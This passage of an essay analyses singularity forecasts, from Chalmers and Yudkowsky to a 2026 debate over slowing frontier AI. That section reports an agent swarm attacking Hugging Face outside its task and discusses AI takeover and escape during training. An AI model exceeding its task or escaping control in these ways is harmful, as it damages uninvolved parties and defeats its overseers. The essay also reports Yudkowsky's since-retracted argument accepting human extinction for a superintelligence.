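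Chalmers also noted that an explosion in one ability may not extend to others, which is easy to miss when they are all called "intelligence". If better programmers write still better programmers, programming ability explodes, but the ability to cure diseases, win wars or make peace doesn't necessarily grow with it. Chalmers thought that enough abilities were probably connected for an explosion to matter, but he called the extent of the connection an open question. The connection could be weak where progress depends on the slow experiments and institutions More described.

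Chalmers's credences were modest for someone who defended the argument. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades (before about 2040). If "surprised" means a probability below 0.2, he gave more than 0.3 to the years between 2040 and 2100. Like Lanier and Pinker, he considered software the main bottleneck and thought hardware trends were a poor guide to the date.

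Chalmers gave no number for the probability of the singularity itself, and that probability could be well below one half. Invented figures of 0.6 for AI by 2100, 0.9 for the step to AI+, 0.7 for the step to AI++ and 0.8 for the absence of defeaters give a probability of about 0.3 that the process starts by 2100 and runs to the end. A person with these credences could accept each of Chalmers's premises as more likely than not and still consider the conclusion unlikely. Chalmers concluded that people should take the hypothesis very seriously, and he thought even a small chance would justify planning for it.

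He thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might decide against building AI, or ban it, and the machines themselves might decline to create successors. When he raised the idea of a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not attempt one, for fear that a foreign power would build AI first.

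## The case that it is a goal to choose, not an event to predict

If a lack of motivation could stop a singularity, as Chalmers thought, its probability depends partly on what people decide to do. In 1998, Yudkowsky answered the question of when it would happen with "The Singularity is when we make it." A programmer who hopes to build the first superhuman mind has to include his own plans in his forecast, unlike a weather forecaster, whose plans won't change the weather.

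### From believers to activists

Mark Plus, a member of the Extropian circle, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000) quoted a similar definition in *The Singularitarian Principles* (revised 2001), then redefined both parts of the word. "Singularity" now meant the event instead of the idea, and "-arian" meant someone who works for a thing instead of someone who believes in it. A Singularitarian became "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity" and who also thinks that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable.

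Under the principle of Activism, a Singularitarian looks for opportunities to help and creates them if there are none. Yudkowsky rated how well the principle fits a person, giving 25 percent for helping when a chance comes along, 50 percent for looking for chances, and 80 percent for full-scale planning. These percentages are not estimates of the probability of a singularity. He admitted that for many people, activism might consist of waiting for something to do.

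The two definitions apply to different people. Suppose Clara puts the probability of a singularity at 0.1 and spends her weekends on AI research to raise it, while Daniel puts it at 0.99 and does nothing. Daniel is a Singularitarian by the 1991 definition, and Clara is one by the 2000 definition.

Another principle, Globalism, excludes people who want a singularity only for themselves. Someone who hopes to be the first copied into a computer and to leave everyone else behind may be trying to cause a singularity but is not a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky compared such a person to a man who wants liberty only for himself and might as easily support a dictatorship as call himself a libertarian.

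He also wrote that people's beliefs about what the Singularity will be like "shouldn't make such a large difference" to what they do. Someone who expects only an economic boom that ends poverty should divide her efforts about the same way as someone who expects every human to become a vast mind. This is true if both think the same work brings the good outcome closer. But the woman who expects a boom might reasonably decide better schools would help more than another AI programmer.

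Kurzweil's definition in *The Singularity Is Near* is much milder. A Singularitarian is anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. This definition requires no action, which fits his view that the trend in technology will produce the Singularity anyway. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* cites his book as an example of the word drifting away from Yudkowsky's principles. According to the Alignment Forum, some people now use the word for anyone who predicts a singularity, and Yudkowsky has suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

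### The rejection of destiny

Under the principle of Ultratechnology, the Singularity is a natural event that technology triggers. Yudkowsky called it "something really cool that happens when we press a button". An event is natural in this sense if it happens because people make it happen, whereas destiny happens whatever anyone does. He did not want Singularitarians to talk about destiny, and he asked anyone who thought the Singularity inevitable for moral reasons, "rather than a possible outcome for causal ones", to keep quiet about it. His reasons were partly practical, since he expected cranks to take over the word otherwise.

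Sandberg had already warned in 1998 that people who see a transcendent singularity as destiny tend to feel helpless. But in the same symposium, Yudkowsky himself seemed to describe it as destiny when he wrote that the Singularity "happens to everyone and it will happen to us".

The two positions are compatible. Greek philosophers discussed the same puzzle, which was known as the "idle argument". It says that if a sick man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so he may as well not call one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that calling the doctor may be part of how he is fated to recover. In the same way, someone can be nearly certain that people will build a superhuman mind because she is nearly certain that they will keep trying, even though it would not happen if they all stopped.

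This argument rebuts fatalism, but it gives any one person little reason to join in. A stadium empties after a match because each person walks out, but it would empty just as surely if one of them had stayed at home. Yudkowsky therefore needed to show what his own effort would change.

### "Singularity 2005"

In 1998 Yudkowsky had T-shirts that said "Singularity 2005". He explained that this was "not a prediction" but "a target date" by which he intended to bring about the singularity. His prediction was the same guess as Vinge's, between 2005 and 2030, though he added that he wouldn't be surprised if it happened the next day. He also said he would have given a 5 percent chance of a singularity when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat ran EURISKO, an early program that could modify its own rules of thumb.

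A target date can be sensible even if the person who sets it expects to miss it. Suppose a small research group has a 2% chance of success by 2005 if it aims for that year and a 0.5% chance if it works at an ordinary pace. A forecaster should say that success by 2005 is very unlikely in either case. The group may still be right to aim for 2005, because doing so makes success by then four times as likely and probably brings eventual success sooner.

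We should also interpret a missed forecast differently from a missed target. If a forecaster gives an event a 0.9 probability of happening by 2005 and it doesn't happen, we should trust her less. If a group misses a target, we learn only that it didn't do enough or that the task was harder than it hoped. "Singularity 2005" was a target, so it would be wrong to list it among the period's failed predictions. The T-shirts also aren't evidence that he thought a singularity was close, since 2005 was the earliest year in the range he had guessed.

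The distinction does make it easy to excuse a missed target date by saying it was never a prediction. A T-shirt has no room for that explanation, and anyone who read it in 1998 would have taken the date for a forecast. Yudkowsky could have prevented the confusion by giving his probability for 2005 next to the target, but he gave none. Hurrying to meet a target might also do harm, a criticism that doesn't apply to a prediction.

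### Working for something unavoidable

Under the principle of Solidarity, Yudkowsky wrote that sooner or later somebody would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that "We can only choose which will come first." He thought the most likely disaster was a war fought with nanotechnology, and that a superintelligence might at least have a conscience, unlike a blindly destructive superweapon. He concluded that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible.

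His other reason for haste was that about 150,000 people were dying each day, by his estimate, and he hoped a superintelligence would end death. All four of his grandparents were still alive, and he did not want them to die.

We can see what effort might change by varying the yearly chances of singularity and destruction for the invented civilization from earlier. The first row gives the original figures.

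| Yearly chance of singularity | Yearly chance of destruction | Probability that the singularity comes first | Average wait for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.67 | 67 years |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.75 | 50 years |
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.80 | 40 years |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.80 | 80 years |

Doubling the chance of a singularity raises the chance of survival from 0.67 to 0.80. Halving the chance of destruction raises it by the same amount but means a longer wait. The race between the two technologies is therefore as good an argument for slowing weapons as for speeding up AI. Yudkowsky preferred speeding up AI because he didn't want to wait and because he thought attempts to slow weapons would fail.

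The table also leaves out whether the superintelligence is good for people. Suppose that at the ordinary pace the singularity has a 0.67 chance of coming first and, if it does, a 0.6 chance of turning out well. The probability of a good outcome is then 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40. If haste raises the chance that the singularity comes first to 0.75 but lowers the chance that it turns out well to 0.5, the probability of a good outcome falls slightly, to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. In 1998 Yudkowsky saw little need to worry about this, because he thought a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it. By the 2001 revision he was less sure, and he later changed his mind about rushing.

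Another of his arguments is far harder to accept. He wrote that even if a superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, people might still share the goal of creating it, because dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. This argument depends on a view about what is worth dying for, which no evidence about computers could support.

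### What effort is worth

The reason to work for an outcome depends on how much the work changes its probability. If *p*₁ is the probability with the effort, *p*₀ the probability without it, and *V* the value of the outcome, then the effort is worth

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V*,

minus whatever it costs. Suppose *V* is 1,000 units. An activist who can raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.35 achieves 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units. One who can raise it from 0.98 to 0.99 achieves only 10. The first has five times as much reason to act, although she is much less confident that the event will happen.

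A step from 0.98 to 0.99 makes a difference in one case out of a hundred, just like a step from 0.30 to 0.31, even though it cuts the chance of failure in half. The original probability does matter in one way, because it limits the size of the shift. Nobody can add more than 0.02 to a probability of 0.98. A low probability leaves more room, but that doesn't help if the activist can't move it much. If her best efforts raise it from 0.001 to 0.002, they make a difference in only one case out of a thousand.

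Someone who thinks the outcome would be terrible can use the same formula with a negative *V*. If a singularity is nearly certain whatever she does, she has almost no reason to campaign against it. Vinge's argument from competition has this effect on opponents and, though people noticed this less, much the same effect on supporters. If competition will produce the machine anyway, one more enthusiast makes very little difference to whether it arrives.

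A person who believes a singularity is nearly certain can still change its date and character. Suppose it is certain, and a good one is worth 1,000 units and a bad one −1,000. Raising the chance of a good one from 0.50 to 0.55 is then worth 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 units, twice as much as the activist achieved by making the event itself more likely. Yudkowsky's definition of a Singularitarian as someone who raises the chance of a singularity therefore fits his own beliefs slightly awkwardly. It makes sense mainly because he thought there was a serious chance that humanity would destroy itself first.

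### The avalanche

Vinge thought the same way in 1993. Immediately after calling the Singularity inevitable, he wrote that "we are the initiators". He compared it to an avalanche, since small things can trigger even the largest one, and argued that people are free to set the initial conditions so that events are less hostile to them. He admitted that the right nudge may not be clear.

Vinge suggested taking the routes through networks and human-computer links as seriously as AI. Among other projects, he proposed giving teams of a human and a computer the kinds of problems that programmers usually leave to a machine alone, so that the teams could use human intuition. He did not want to cut the funding for AI. But if four routes lead to a singularity, people can choose which to work on even if they can't prevent it.

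The avalanche is an awkward comparison for someone who wants to steer. If a small push can send the snow anywhere, and nobody can tell where, each push is as likely to do harm as good. Bostrom's objection to complete unpredictability applies here too, since someone who can't anticipate the results of her actions has no reason to try to steer. In the formula, her probability of a good outcome is the same whatever she does, so the difference is zero.

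Bostrom argued that the makers of a superintelligence would be able to influence what it valued, and that it would then reshape the world to fit those values. Under his "track hypothesis", the future contains a fairly small number of tracks, one for each set of values the makers might plausibly have, and once events are on a track, they follow it to the end. If this is right, the decisive choice comes early and people can understand it, even if they can't picture the world at the end of the track. He allowed that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values that nobody intended.

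Yudkowsky was in a more difficult position, because he said both that human concepts would not survive the Singularity and that it was good. His reason in 1998 was that minds smarter than ours would be better at working out what is good and at achieving it. That is quite a strong prediction about superintelligences. Someone who could predict nothing beyond the Singularity would have no more reason to call it desirable than catastrophic.

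### Relinquishment

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the opposite choice in April 2000. In his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products could copy themselves, and because small groups could use them without large factories or rare materials. He thought computers would be powerful enough for thinking machines by about 2030. He proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and limit their pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

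Joy took the possibility of a singularity as seriously as any Extropian did. He would arguably count as a Singularitarian under Kurzweil's definition, which only requires someone to understand the Singularity and reflect on it, but he was an opponent under Yudkowsky's.

Joy's precedent was the renunciation of biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be difficult but thought it was possible, and he wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the one doctors have. However, the features that make the technologies frightening also make a ban hard to enforce. If small groups can build them with little more than knowledge, inspectors will find those groups very hard to catch.

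Yudkowsky had a general answer to proposals of this kind in the principle of Nonsuppression, which does not mention Joy. He believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a short war across the whole planet, and he still opposed banning or regulating it. He gave four reasons:

- A ban in the industrial democracies would leave the development to rogue states or terrorists.
- For everyone who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, there is probably someone who feels the reverse. If each group tries to suppress the other's technology, both lose, and people with less foresight end up in charge.
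- Fear of technology spreads. A politician who learns enough to regulate nanotechnology will want to regulate AI as well.
- People can't trust themselves to know which technologies the future needs. Nanotechnology might turn out to be necessary for the hardware of an AI.

The worry about rogue states is the most important of these, and it has some historical support. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge program to make them. Yudkowsky's own example was the atomic bomb. He thought the Allies could not have refused to build it without risking a victory for Hitler. The German project never came close to a bomb, but the Allies could not have known that when they started. Yudkowsky did accept efforts to stop dangerous technologies from spreading once somebody had developed them.

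His reason about the spread of fear would persuade only people who already agree with him, because someone who thinks AI is as dangerous as nanotechnology would welcome a law about one leading to a law about the other. His fourth reason also counts against his own proposal to accelerate AI, because if people can't know which technologies are safe to suppress, they can't know which are safe to accelerate either.

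### The dispute over pace in 2026

By 2026, people inside the AI companies were arguing about whether to slow down. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signers included chief executives and chief scientists. According to Fortune (2026), the signers wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the industry, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

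The signers wanted a slowdown to be possible later, but as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request is less demanding than Joy's, and even someone who thinks a slowdown will probably be unnecessary can support it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the companies wanted help because each would be at a disadvantage if it slowed down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two labs each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each lab gains a point by racing in either case, so both race and get 2. Yudkowsky used the same dilemma in 2000 to argue against restraint, because he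 was thinking of enthusiasts who sabotage each other's technologies.

The numbers depend on how dangerous the labs think racing is. If a lab expects only 2.5 points from racing alone, because it fears a disaster that would also hurt itself, it prefers to slow down as long as the other lab does. The labs would then mainly need a reliable way to check on each other.

In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, so capabilities were advancing much faster. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars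 of damage.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators address the dilemma most directly, because they let each company see whether the others are keeping their promises.

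Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he believed an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. For him, the value of a delay depended on what people could do with it. Yudkowsky had not considered this when he asked what the point would be of leaving the problem to a later generation.

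A delay can also let somebody else get ahead. Suppose that a careful developer has a 0.10 chance of causing a disaster and a careless one 0.25, and that there is a 0.2 chance that the careless one arrives first. The overall risk is

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.13.

If the careful developer slows down and cuts its own risk to 0.07, the total risk falls to about 0.11, provided the careless developer is no more likely to win. If the delay raises the careless developer's chance of winning to 0.4, the total risk rises to about 0.14. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone can favor a slowdown that includes every developer and oppose one by a single company.

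The two governments that matter most did not welcome Amodei's plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump refused a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's development. Elon Musk had endorsed Amodei's essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow. Companies could instead withhold what they had developed. That would reduce misuse by the public but would do nothing about an AI that escapes during training or is already helping to build its successor.

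Others objected to the harm a slowdown would do. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity agrees that people must keep control of how AI is developed, but warns that fear of self-improving AI could lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a sickness, block progress in medicine and ignore the effects on economic growth and national security. Yudkowsky's concern about the people who die each day was an early form of this objection.

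Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thought people could change the risk from AI by how they build it and, with the right choices, make it very small. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. At the end of November he proposed legislation, and one of his five principles was a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one, while Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, accepting a longer delay only if its rivals must accept it too.

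Amodei is right that the probability of disaster isn't fixed, but it doesn't follow that people can make it very small. If the best possible choices reduced it from 0.5 to 0.4, they would be well worth making, but the remaining risk would still be terrible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that things will go well if everyone does their job.

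Dave Karpf (2026) thought the important question was who gets to choose. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse and wrote that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." But he did not want the companies to regulate themselves, and he noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A leading company may have sincere reasons for a slowdown and still profit from one that keeps its rivals behind.

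Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, a narrower version of what Joy had asked for. Amodei considered even a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, which is nearly the same argument Vinge had made against a ban in 1993. But Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

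## Whether hope and fear distorted the probabilities

In a 1998 comment, Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge wrote that he wanted to answer "Yes, yes!" and that knowing this bias should make him very careful. He had noticed that many of the most successful ideologies claim both that something is good and that history is bringing it anyway. He thought this combination persuades people whether or not the claims are true, though he added that "sometimes the combo assertion is true!"

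Vinge didn't explain why it works so well to claim that a cause is both good and certain to win. One likely reason is that each claim answers a doubt the other leaves open. People may expect a good cause to fail, and they may see no reason to like a cause just because it will win. Those who believe both claims can join the winning side with a clear conscience. Marxists, for example, described the end of capitalism as both just and certain.

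In his reply to Brin, Vinge also said he suspected he had entered the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that "fit some kind of inner needs". He thought any researcher who denies having such a bias is deceiving himself. Skeptics are equally open to this bias, since a person with a comfortable life has reason to hope the future will resemble the past.

Hope alone did not decide what everyone believed about a singularity. Max More looked forward to becoming a superintelligence but predicted only a Surge. Bill Joy dreaded thinking machines but took them very seriously as a prospect for about 2030. These two cases can't show that everyone else was unbiased, but they do show that people could separate their forecasts from their wishes.

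### "Too awful to accept"

David Brin seemed not to separate how likely he thought a singularity was from how much he feared the alternative. In his 1998 comment, he wrote that he believed in "the high likelihood of a coming singularity" and that the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". Weapons of mass destruction, from atomic bombs to germs, were spreading to more nations, groups and individuals, and he thought everyone was doomed without a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom. He saw three possible futures: some form of singularity, or at least a shift to a higher and more knowledgeable society; self-destruction; and a retreat into a traditional society that discourages exploration.

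Taken literally, Brin's sentence is wishful thinking. Being unable to bear the thought of cancer doesn't make a patient less likely to have it. Dread can reduce a preventable danger by making people work harder to prevent it, but the evidence that the danger has fallen is what their work has achieved, and the dread adds nothing to that evidence. Brin did offer some evidence of this kind, claiming that education and good sense in Western countries had never been higher. Vinge was less reassured. He thought that a tendency for intelligent species to destroy themselves would be a better explanation than the Singularity for why we see no other civilizations.

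A kinder interpretation is that Brin, like Vinge with his "non-catastrophic outcome", was assuming that civilization survives. If self-destruction has a probability of 0.5, a singularity 0.4 and a retreat 0.1, the probability of a singularity given survival is 0.8, which is a "high likelihood".

This reasoning is sound, but the result depends on how likely a retreat is. If a retreat has a probability of 0.3 and a singularity 0.2, the conditional probability falls to 0.4. Brin's own account of history makes a retreat hard to dismiss. He wrote that the vast majority of human cultures had repressed individualism, progress and suspicion of authority, because these threatened the stable order on which ruling classes depended. Traditional societies would then be the most durable kind we know. (They did not have to survive germ warfare, so their record may be a poor guide.)

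Brin's sentence could also be advice to act as if a singularity were coming. A chess player in a losing position may choose the one line that wins if her opponent blunders. She can do this without believing that he will blunder, because every other line loses. Similarly, when we choose a plan, we can ignore any futures that would be equally bad whatever we did.

That is a good rule for decisions, but it does not support believing in a "high likelihood". It also applies only to disasters that nobody can affect, and people can affect the likelihood of nuclear war. Someone who could lower the probability of self-destruction from 0.6 to 0.5 by working on arms control would make a serious mistake by planning only for the worlds that survive. Brin himself thought people could improve their chances, for example by keeping information open so that they could hold one another accountable.

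On every interpretation, Brin assumed that a singularity would be a way out. Vinge noted that his own version did not rule out "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". Brin avoided this problem partly by defining his singularity as "a higher and more knowledgeable society", which sounds like a success. A person could therefore accept Brin's probability for his kind of singularity and give a different one for Vinge's.

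### The comparison with religion

Symposium participants compared the singularity with religion well before most of their critics did. Brin placed it in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of being through knowledge and skill instead of prayer. Earlier examples were Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, the 1950s promise of nuclear energy "too cheap to meter", and the 1970s enthusiasm for space colonies. He noticed that such dreams often came with contempt for existing society, which is frequently unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds".

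Damien Broderick, who had written a book about the singularity, called the idea "a profoundly suspect suggestion" because people had heard similar prophecies in religious accounts of the end of the world. He regretted that the expected dates were so close to those of the superstitious. Max More saw in the idea "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and argued that such an attractive idea deserved critical examination. Peter McCluskey complained that the word "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a sudden jump where an S-shaped curve was more realistic. He suggested "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked the new name but said it also had religious associations.

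Brin and Broderick both made the comparison and still took a singularity seriously, so they did not consider it a refutation. Yudkowsky's comment shows why the comparison came to mind so easily. He called the final stage the "Techno-Rapture" and warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity.

The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), traced Western enthusiasm for technology to the Christian hope of recovering the perfection that Adam lost. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). In his account, both groups feel alienated from the present world, expect a transcendent new one, and believe that people will receive new bodies to live in it. For Kurzweil and Moravec, the new body is a machine or a computer simulation.

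These parallels are real, but they don't settle whether the forecast is true. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky why it was wrong to call the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast facts "by psychoanalyzing people", which "never works". He argued that a machine that can improve itself would either speed up or fizzle out, depending on what improvements are possible, and that some people would be escapist in either case. He compared the question to whether there are goblins in the closet, where the belief is childish but the way to check it is to open the door and look.

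Yudkowsky is right that the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the ring structure of benzene from a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but chemists accept the structure because of experiments. Still, "never works" is too strong, because motives matter when we can't check someone's reasons and have to rely on their judgment.

For example, suppose an enthusiast would say that superhuman AI is feasible with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.8 if it isn't. When he says so, a listener who started at 0.5 should move only to

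0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

A reluctant witness might assert a claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. After hearing her assert it, a listener who started at even odds should believe it with probability 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. Yudkowsky's claim that, with enough resources, he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years was an enthusiast's testimony. If the comparison with religion is fair, it is a reason to discount such testimony, but not an argument that anyone can check.

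We can also use the comparison with religion to decide which parts of a forecast to check most carefully. Hope could easily lead people to believe that the change will come in their own lifetimes, that it will end death and that the new minds will be kind. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires none of these beliefs. The likeness to religion is therefore a better reason to doubt Kurzweil's promises of immortality than to doubt that machines can design better machines.

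### Forecasts that change the outcome

Anders Sandberg worried more about how the belief affects people, and warned that those who see a singularity as destiny tend to feel helpless. He considered the Transcension, in which people become something wholly unknowable, the most dangerous of his three meanings of the singularity because it was the most overwhelming. Many discussions ended with the statement that nobody can predict anything beyond the singularity, much as a believer might end one with "It is the Will of God". Broderick concluded that people who put off thinking about the subject because it seems too frightening or too silly will lose the chance to influence what happens.

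If people believe that nobody can steer events, they won't try, and their belief can come true. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called this a "self-fulfilling prophecy". His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and all withdraw their money.

Forecasts of a singularity can also attract money and effort. Brian Atkins, who had made his money in a startup, funded the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to help bring one about. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, may also be partly self-fulfilling. Sandberg listed industry expectations among the forces behind it. A chip maker that expects its rivals to keep up the usual pace has to plan for the same pace or lose its customers. The hardware trend that Vinge and Kurzweil used as evidence was therefore partly the result of a forecast that the industry already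 believed.

Vinge described a much more dangerous example in his reply to Sandberg. Two nations are trying to build a superintelligence, and each is convinced that whoever succeeds first will win a final victory. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the last hours of the race both take very big chances. Vinge thought this "might be a real extinction event". The two nations would behave this way even if they were wrong that the first to succeed would win.

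The same problem came up in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, expected that learning to make AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so he thought a group that did the safety work first was unlikely to win. Yudkowsky replied that people must put rivals and time pressure out of their minds before they can see what the problem requires. Legg's forecast was reasonable, but developers who hurry because of it make it more likely to come true.

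A forecast can also defeat itself by provoking resistance. Warnings about the Y2K problem led companies to repair their programs, and the repairs made the warnings look exaggerated. If a forecaster persuades governments that a dangerous singularity is close, they may try to stop it.

A simple model covers both effects. Let *q* be the probability that a trusted forecaster announces and *p* the probability that the event then has. If the forecast attracts builders, we might have

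*p* = 0.2 + 0.5*q*.

An announcement of 0.9 makes the true probability 0.65, and an announcement of 0.1 makes it 0.25. If the forecast provokes resistance instead, we might have

*p* = 0.6 − 0.5*q*,

and an announcement of 0.9 lowers the true probability to 0.15. In both cases, the only announcement that turns out to be correct is 0.4. A forecaster who knows how her audience will react can take the reaction into account and still be honest.

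The forecaster who announces a probability of 0.9 to builders is overconfident even though she makes the event more likely. If the machine is impossible, *p* is zero whatever anyone announces. Nobody in the 1998 debate tried to estimate the size of these effects. They were probably small at first for an audience on an email list.

### Yudkowsky's retractions

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of posts about the mistakes he had made between 1996 and 2002. They are the best account we have of how hope affected one participant's reasoning. He warned that he didn't trust his memory of his old arguments, but his 1998 comment survives and contains the most important mistake.

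Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knew at once that he would spend his life trying to create one. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he describes what followed as a "happy death spiral", in which his admiration for intelligence led him to accept false but pleasant beliefs about it. For instance, he became sure that the speed of light would be no barrier to a superintelligence. When somebody asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as a refusal to admit how much intelligence matters.

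By 1997 he had an argument that building a superintelligence must be right. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Either life has a meaning or it does not.
2. If it does not, all outcomes are worth the same, so this case can't affect any decision.
3. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning.
4. People have failed to find out what the meaning is, so they need a superintelligence to find it for them.
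5. Building one is therefore the right thing to do, if anything is.

This argument resembles the advice to ignore futures that we can't affect, and it fails because the case it ignores still matters. Even if life has no ultimate meaning, people would prefer that a machine not kill them. The argument also assumes that a mind that discovers what is right will feel compelled to do it. In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky had admitted that if morality was arbitrary he "could be suicidally wrong", but he kept his conclusion.

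The objection about people's preferences occurred to Yudkowsky in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls thinking about Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would probably prefer not to die even if life were meaningless. It seemed wrong to Yudkowsky to take Atkins's money for a project that ignored this preference. He expected to need only a small fix, and he began to work out how programmers could give an AI a morality to fall back on. He had never before tried to think about morality in enough detail to program it.

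In 2001, as Yudkowsky tells it, he still didn't admit that the 1997 argument was wrong. He regarded "Friendly AI", a machine its programmers deliberately make safe and good for people, as a contingency plan for the "unlikely event" that life had no meaning. A second plan made doubt less frightening, and he could now admit a 10 percent chance that he was wrong. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he compares the next stage to an army's slow retreat. He gave the other view more and more probability while finding new reasons for the same plan.

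Giving up a belief gradually is a mistake when someone already has the evidence against it, even if every step is in the right direction. If a man gives a view a probability of 0.1 today but is sure that he will give it 0.6 next year, once he has faced the evidence he already has, he should give it 0.6 now. In late 2002, when Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 AI proposals, he realized that he had avoided changing his mind for six years. He decided that he had to stop and say that he wasn't ready to build an AI.

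He thought he had been applying two standards of evidence, asking "Am I allowed to believe?" about conclusions he liked and "Am I forced to believe?" about those he disliked. Someone who accepts welcome claims at a probability of 0.2 but unwelcome ones only at 0.95 will accept a claim to which the evidence gives a probability of 0.5 if he likes it and reject it if he doesn't. He can cite the evidence to defend either decision.

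Fear also helped to mislead Yudkowsky, because his worry about a nanotechnology war made him hurry ahead with the best ideas he had. He adds in *My Best and Worst Mistake* that he had refused to define "intelligence" because he had seen others define it badly. This refusal let him reason carelessly about what his whole plan depended on. He came to think that nobody should build a superintelligence on a best guess, however urgent the reasons seem.

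He withdrew the belief that a superintelligence would automatically be moral and the argument that building one must be right. He also gave up his confidence about the speed of light, his view that consciousness needs physics that no computer can reproduce, and his disbelief in a mathematics of intelligence. But he still thought of intelligence as "the lever that lifts worlds", and he still thought a machine might improve itself into a superintelligence. He also kept some of the hope. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from late 2008, he imagined a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules and then fades into the background.

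In a later interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky said that outcomes "are not good by default" and that making them good would take hard work. He had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings. He also allowed that there is a "conceivable world" with no intelligence explosion, a much less certain position than his 1998 claim that a singularity happens to everyone.

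If hope had been the main support for his belief in an intelligence explosion, losing it should have greatly weakened the belief. He stopped expecting a good result but kept taking the explosion seriously, which suggests that the belief had other support. By 2002, however, he had also spent six years on the subject, and a frightening forecast made his new work on safety seem as important as the hopeful one had made his old work.

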